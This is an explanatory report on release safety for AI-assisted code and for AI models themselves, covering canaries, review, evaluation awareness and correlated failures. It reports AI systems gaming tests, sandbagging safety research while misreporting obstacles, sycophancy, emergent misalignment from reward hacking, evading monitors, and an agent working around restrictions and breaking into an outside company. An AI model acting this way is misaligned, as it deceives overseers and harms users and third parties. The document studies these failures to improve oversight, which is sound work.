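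In its statement, Amazon also calls the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI", even though it soon goes on to describe the AI tool's bad advice. The company apparently means that its systems should have stopped one engineer's mistake from spreading so far. That is a fair criticism of the release process, whoever had written the code. Amazon seems to have tightened that process. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of the most important systems, under which engineers must get two reviews and document a change before deploying it.

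A similar dispute arose earlier at Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that a cost calculator was down for 13 hours in December after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". In a reply quoted by GeekWire, Amazon said that someone had misconfigured the tool's access, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

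Even if the Financial Times is right on every point, these outages can't show that AI-assisted changes fail more often. If AI tools helped with half of Amazon's changes and made no difference to their quality, they would still be involved in about half of its outages. Job cuts are another possible explanation. Several engineers told the newspaper that the cuts had increased urgent incidents, which Amazon denies.

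### What engineering leaders report

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that 94% rated AI-written code better than human-written code at review, and 78% said they had more production incidents that they could trace to AI-written code.

Both answers can be sincere, and the second can be true even if AI-written code is no worse than other code. If a company's share of AI-written code rises from 20% to 60%, it should expect three times as many incidents from that code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a more direct comparison from the same survey, in which AI-written code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in production as peer-reviewed human code. But most of the teams also said they often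 released AI-written code without checking it line by line, so some of the difference could come from how carefully the code was reviewed rather than from whether AI wrote it.

In October, *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% said their organisation had suffered a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

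A large company makes so many changes that even very reliable code would produce a figure this high. Suppose a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each independently has probability p of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, which reaches 81% when p is about 0.17%, or one change in 600. With 10,000 changes, a rate of one in 6,000 gives the same chance. A survey of the same companies about human-written code might well produce a similar number.

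Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work. According to paddo, Faros's records of 22,000 developers show that changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. This data doesn't rely on managers' memories, but it measures how much code skipped review, not how much of that code failed. As paddo notes, neither New Relic nor Faros matches reviewed changes with their later failures.

Independent researchers also find that a lot of AI-assisted code gets little human attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes people made with AI help in the open-source projects it studied drew no review or comment from anyone else. It is less clear that AI is the reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others.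 The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may have caused it. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-assisted and other code.

### A company that tripled its output

The most detailed of these sources, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 28 months at an unnamed business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their number of merged *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which others can review before it is merged. The company shared its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

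By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Because more developers were contributing, the company's total rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, and AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
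| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and find that AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They add that merging is a weak sign of quality once review has become more lenient. They put more weight on *reverts*, pull requests that undo an earlier change. If careless review had let more bad code through, reverts should have become more common, but their share of all pull requests fell slightly. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the revert rate misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

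### What a flat revert rate can hide

A steady revert rate still means more reverts when the number of pull requests grows. At this company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times, and the number of developers also grew.

The rate also depends on how many faults people notice. Suppose a company used to make 1,000 changes a month, of which 4% were faulty, and its engineers noticed and undid half of the faulty ones. Volume then grows 3.1 times. The last two columns of this invented example show two things that could have happened to quality:

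| | Before | Same quality | Worse code, fewer faults noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 124 (4%) | 248 (8%) |
| Noticed and undone | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty changes left in use | 20 | 62 | 186 |

The revert rate is the same in all three columns. The study does not show that the company is in the last column, but fewer people now read the code, so they probably notice a smaller share of its faults than before.

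He and colleagues also counted reverts without tracing which change each one undid. They found that AI-written pull requests are about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom label their reverts as AI-written, but it doesn't show whether AI or people wrote the code being reverted.

Engineers can also repair a fault without reverting anything, and an agent makes that easy. Bug fixes per developer rose an estimated 2.6 times, faster than new features at 2.1 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. To check whether developers were going back to repair their own AI-written work, they looked at the week after each merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more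 likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier.

That is mildly reassuring, but the check doesn't count fixes by colleagues. Even its longer version stops after 14 days, whereas the fault behind the Microsoft 365 outage had been in production for more than three months. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new repositories, so other companies may do worse.

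Other studies that He and colleagues review follow code after it merges, and their findings conflict. Popescu and others found that developers rewrite or delete agent-written code more often than human-written code. In a controlled experiment, Borg and others found no extra difficulty when developers changed code that others had written with AI help. Neither result measures how often the code fails in production.

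### More changes through the same rollout

Even if AI-written code is as reliable as human code, a company that releases more code will have more failures. If volume triples, the share of changes that cause an incident has to fall by two thirds to keep the number of incidents the same.

Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things. It also needs to roll back changes that aren't faulty. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?*, a post promoting its experimentation product, reports that the company rolls back 42% of the experiments it runs on that product. Some of those features may have worked without helping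 users, but nobody could tell until users had spent time with them.

Observation time is hard to expand. The shop takes 20,000 orders a day, so a 5% canary gets 1,000 of them. If the owner tests one release at a time, all the releases in a day have to share those orders:

| Releases a day | Orders in each canary | Chance that the shipping bug occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% |
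| 2 | 500 | 92% |
| 10 | 100 | 39% |

Someone still has to notice that an order's total is wrong. If a fault shows only as a rise in the ordinary failure rate, halving the number of orders in each canary makes the smallest detectable rise about 41% larger (a factor of √2).

To avoid that without exposing more customers, the owner could put several changes into one release. Many companies may be doing this unintentionally, since 79% of the leaders in Undo's survey said their release cycles were no faster than before AI. If developers write more and release no more often, each release contains more changes.

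Suppose each change has a 1% chance of a fault that the canary would catch. A release with ten changes then fails about 10% of the time, and one with fifty fails about 39% of the time. Rolling back a failed release usually removes many good changes along with the bad one.

The team then has to find the change that caused the failure. With twenty changes in the release, they can test half of them, keep whichever half fails, and repeat, which takes up to five rounds. If each round is a three-hour canary, five rounds take 15 hours, during which agents will have written more changes. This method can also fail. If changes to discount codes and gift cards each work alone but break when combined, splitting the release may put them in different halves, and both halves will pass.

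A service can roll back releases often and still be reliable. According to paddo, Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, about 18%, while staying above 99.999% reliability. Stripe hasn't disclosed how many of the 1,100 were false alarms.

Published figures from CloudKitchens, which handles online food orders, show how a gate can improve while volume grows. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the company's canary system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter. Canary releases rose by only 28%, so the system blocked about 42% more per release (1.82/1.28 = 1.42).

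Dauginis and Chen credit the increase to a better canary, though worse code could also produce it. They write that they hadn't yet seen a decline in code quality, thanks to careful human inspection. They describe several improvements to the canary system, including a statistical test that works better on small samples, which helps when each canary gets less traffic. Another improvement was tracking whole operations across several services, because a canary can look healthy while it breaks something else. In some of their outages, a new version introduced a data format that the old version couldn't read. The canary then had *fewer* errors than the control, since only the canary could process the new data.

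Dauginis and Chen also describe how to tell whether the canary has improved or the code has got worse. People at CloudKitchens label a random sample of releases as good or bad, and an AI system classifies the rest, so the company can estimate how many bad releases its canary misses. If the share of releases that are bad stays level while the share of bad releases missed falls, the canary has improved. Dauginis and Chen don't publish those rates or separate out the releases that contained AI-written code, but a company that keeps such labels could do both.

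## Testing and gradually releasing AI systems themselves

CloudKitchens labels releases as good or bad, which is harder to do when the release is a chat assistant. The shop owner can still write test conversations for her assistant and then give it to 1% of customers first, but she will learn less from either step than she did with the checkout.

One reason is that customers can write anything. Last year's orders were a reasonable sample of next month's, but the shop has no record of what customers write to an assistant that didn't exist then. Customers will also change what they write once they find out which complaints get them a discount.

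The assistant's replies also vary, unlike the checkout's totals. Suppose 2% of its replies to one particular complaint promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. A single test of that complaint passes 98% of the time, and even 100 repeats all pass 13% of the time (0.98^100 = 0.13).

Someone also has to judge the assistant's replies. An instruction like "be generous when we are at fault" doesn't settle how generous the assistant should be or who was at fault, so the specification is incomplete and two careful judges may disagree. If the assistant can also pay refunds and send emails, rolling it back won't undo some of its mistakes.

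AI developers acknowledge that they can't test everything. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three ways of checking whether models behave as their developers intend: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up records without telling the user.

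### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts, while users of a popular model send billions a day. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, or a million failures per billion conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how close each prompt came to causing a failure. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly drawn reply to it shows the bad behaviour. Two prompts may both pass a test even though one causes a failure once in 1,000 replies and the other once in a billion. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those will be when users send many more prompts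 than the testers did:

1. Collect a sample of prompts and estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line.
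4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest probability among n prompts.

Suppose the owner tests 1,000 messages for improper refund promises. The top 1% of messages have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.01%, or 10^−4, and the very highest is 0.1%, or 10^−3. As the share shrinks from one message in 100 to one in 1,000, the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the points lie on a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten:

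| Messages | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

If the assistant had answered each of the 1,000 test messages once, it would probably have made no improper promises. But among a million messages, the owner should expect at least one that would lead the assistant to make such a promise in about one of every 20 replies to it.

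Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 messages has a 0.001% chance of producing an improper promise, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

To measure such low probabilities by sampling, the owner would need tens of thousands of replies to each message. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful answer instead, using the probabilities it assigns to each next piece of text. This takes little computation, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same answer.

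The main experiment used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

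Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. In most of these misses, the predicted and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. But the difference still matters to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen once or a thousand times in a billion requests.

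The experiments covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They always drew test prompts from the same source as deployment prompts, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would break. The method also assumes that a model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in real use.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and newer ones seem to be better at it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that the rate at which a model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

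A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this in six models, using a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that a model's internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the model may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

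Developers now report evaluation awareness in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the choices changed. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is, or by how much.

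Other developers' models also show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when they are being tested. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

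The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found an example by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that line and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

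*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. According to Infobae, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They voiced awareness of being tested in 57% to 84% of cases in the test and 5% to 23% in real use.

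The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings, which was correct | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

An attacker can plant instructions in a document that an agent reads, and a well-behaved agent should ignore them. A model that thought the warning was a planted instruction would presumably have ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then tried changing the prompt. Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right purpose and telling them the wrong one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The real-use cases only approximately matched the test, and six models is a small sample.

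The two findings may be compatible, because in both cases the models may have been trying to do what they thought the testers wanted. The line that made Fable 5.2 cheat less told the model the benchmark measured behaviour, which nearly states the test's purpose.

Either kind of gap undermines the statistics. Suppose the shop's assistant promises improper refunds in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations as tests, it will make improper promises in 0.2% of tests but 0.9% of real conversations. Running ten times as many tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2%.

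Low scores on tests for cheating are hard to interpret for the same reason. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in 25 scenarios run by the testing company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the test in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference between the models. But Claude Opus 5.5 gamed Gray Swan's tests in 4.1% of runs and cheated about 30% of the time on the benchmark that peralice helps to develop, so the absolute figures depend heavily on the scenarios.

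### Making tests more like real use

A developer can try to make tests that a model won't recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a simulation of real use that the company can run on a new model before release. Models showed signs of thinking they were being tested about as often in these simulations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The simulation also predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. Where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between versions, the simulation's estimates were more accurate than a forecast based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases.

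That is encouraging, but the number of cases is small, and simulations are harder to build for agents. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can recognise even a simulation based on real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent. Hidden tests for code become less useful as information about them leaks to the agent. Simulations can become less useful even without leaks, because models improve and a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

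Outsiders may soon be able to say more about how good such tests are. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said some Transluce staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### When gaming coding tests changes other behaviour

A false pass in training can teach a model to write wrong code, and the effects may extend beyond code. In a November 2025 paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheating worked.

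The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave when it had no test to game. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the research project's own. The researchers had set up the training to make cheating likely, so the result shows that this can happen, not that it happens to every model that games a test.

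Three things helped: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in its later safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour mostly didn't follow, perhaps because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does forbidden things.

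Standard safety training, which used chat-style conversations, was less successful. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who ran only those tests would have concluded that the problem was gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) claims more broadly that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour behind contextual triggers. Such a model would have something like the latent defect in Microsoft's gateway.

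### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Feedback from real users can mislead developers, just as unreliable tests before release can. It misled OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

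The update had gone through several checks:

- **Tests on fixed sets of prompts.** These generally looked good, but none that could block a release measured sycophancy.
- **Conversations with expert testers.** Some said that the model felt slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
- **A comparison on a small number of users**, like the canary and control at the shop. Users seemed to like the new version.

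OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The comparison measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had also used ratings from users to train the update, as an extra signal of which replies to reward. OpenAI thinks that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

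So the developer was training the model on much the same thing it used to judge the release. This is similar to an agent revising its code against visible tests, with people's reactions as the tests. A larger comparison would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, but it could not have shown that they liked it for the wrong reason. Similarly, the shop owner could not tell from a high satisfaction score that an assistant agrees to every refund.

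The rollout itself was quick:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The update reaches everyone |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is behaving badly and changes its standing instructions that night |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI recognised GPT‑4o's sycophancy about two days after the release was complete, so the staged rollout did little to limit it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback restored the old model within a day, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the new model's advice.

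OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the metrics look good. Giving more weight to expert testers makes sense after this failure, but it's hard to know how much, because OpenAI doesn't say how often those testers have felt that an update was slightly off when it turned out to be fine.

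### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

A model's answers can also get worse without anyone changing the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault, on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the system distributed traffic among servers made it much more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

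The second fault began on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

The third was a defect in the compiler for one type of chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next pieces of text, and the defect sometimes made it return completely wrong ones. A workaround for a different problem had accidentally hidden the defect. In late August, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause of that problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the defect. It was hard to reproduce because it could come and go with unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

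Anthropic used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and small canary groups, and none of them caught the faults in time. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the task can still succeed. The test results were also noisy. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 79.84%. By the formula used earlier for rare faults, a 5% canary would need about 400,000 graded answers to detect that drop reliably.

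Users complained, but their complaints were confusing because the faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different systems, while many users saw nothing unusual. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the team didn't immediately connect them to what it regarded as a routine change in traffic sharing.

Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the second fault on 2 September, began deploying a fix for the first on 4 September, and dealt with the third over the following days. It switched to an exact method for choosing text, added a check for unexpected characters, and wrote tests that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. Continuous testing should help with faults like the first, which grew because of a later change more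 than three weeks after it appeared, when a canary for the original change would have ended.

### Poor work on some tasks

A fault in a model's behaviour can be even harder to notice if it appears only in certain kinds of work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report about a model the company had already released. Researchers noticed that on safety tasks, GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this as misbehaviour.

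To check the impression, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and 16% on the others. As with the shop's rule linking two orders, this check doesn't require knowing how well the model should do, because the description alone shouldn't make a difference.

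An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically. He thought a simpler explanation was that it treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation fairly well. Whatever the cause, someone had to suspect the gap before a test could confirm it.

### Two releases that OpenAI stopped

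Staged rollouts sometimes catch problems that tests miss. In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its own staff access to a model designed to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company's existing tests had missed certain problems with the model. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it published its results on a public website although it had been told to share them only inside the company.

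OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to better retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each step can look acceptable even if the sequence leads to a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI had built the safeguards after studying failures like these, so the replay was closer to a visible test than a held-out one. Renewed use provided better evidence. After several weeks, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

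In this case, the limited release caught what the tests had missed. It worked because the people using the model could see what it did and report it, and because OpenAI was willing to stop. Even so, some effects were permanent. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other people had already used them in their work. The results were harmless, but if the model had published private customer data, it would have been just as hard to take back.

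A developer can also stop a release before it reaches users. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A failed test isn't perfect evidence either, since the models Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in a test than in real use. But a developer that wrongly delays a model loses time and money itself, whereas its customers and others may be harmed if it wrongly releases one.

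OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted by thezvi, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its similar scores are weaker evidence of alignment than GPT-6 Astra's were, because it recognises tests more often and is better at avoiding monitors.

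### Tests that cause harm

Developers can usually test ordinary code on a computer where nothing important can break, but this is harder to arrange for an agent that can search for ways out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. METR investigated and concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, the break-in was a case of specification gaming.

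It wasn't the only such case that summer. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) writes that gaming by AI systems had by then affected real companies and involved at least three AI developers. He traces the pattern back to an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a chess program it couldn't beat fairly, and interfered with the game in 88% of its runs. That harmed nobody outside the laboratory, but a more skilled agent with internet access can harm other people by doing the same sort of thing.

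OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes stages that begin with research in isolated environments, followed by use inside the company and then by customers. An incident during a test happens in the first stage, before a canary release can limit the damage, so the test environment has to be secure enough to contain a model whose abilities the developer hasn't measured yet.

Isolation also makes tests less realistic. If the shop owner wants to test whether her assistant misuses its power to pay refunds, connecting it to a real bank account could lose her money, so it is sensible to use a simulated account that pays nobody. But if the simulated balance never changes after a refund, a newer model may detect the simulation, and she will then learn only how the assistant behaves when it detects a test.

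## Combining tests, review and rollout into a case for safety

Tests, review and a staged rollout each miss some faults, but a fault has to get past all three to reach every customer. A team that uses all three should be safer than a team that relies on one. How much safer depends on whether the three checks miss the same faults.

### What gets past two gates

Take tests and review first. The chance that a fault gets past both is

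P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(review misses, given that the tests missed).

Suppose tests miss 10% of faults and review misses 30%. If review is equally good at finding the faults that tests miss and the faults that tests catch, the two checks are independent, and 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of faults get past both. But if review misses 80% of the faults that tests miss, 8% get past both. Review's overall miss rate is still 30% if it misses about 24% of the faults that tests catch.

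A team that knows only the two separate miss rates can't tell which case it is in. It can find out roughly by planting 300 known faults in copies of the code, running the tests, and giving the reviewer the 30 or so copies that pass. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the result will probably be optimistic.

Dependence between the tests and the review can also help catch faults. If the tests miss 10% of faults, a reviewer who concentrates on things the tests can't check, such as security, might miss only 10% of those. Then 1% of all faults would escape both.

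### Programs that fail together

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions at once and takes the majority answer. Engineers once hoped this would make software very reliable because different teams would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same requirements for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each student wrote a version, with instructions not to discuss the project, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested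 reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be the ones that remain after testing, because compilers and tests catch ordinary slips more easily than misconceptions. If so, a second check is less useful after the tests than its overall record suggests.

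Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others. One program's failure on an input suggests that the input is hard, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Forty years after the original, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students, using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. The other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with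 about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs, including some written in different languages and some written by different companies' agents. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

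Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs could outvote it. But the worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong at the same time.

### Language models share mistakes

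*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the programs all came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain, so using different models helps, but only partly.

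Models also share mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

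These figures don't apply directly to code review. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so models that guess at random will sometimes agree. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, so better models may not solve the problem.

### When one model writes, tests and reviews

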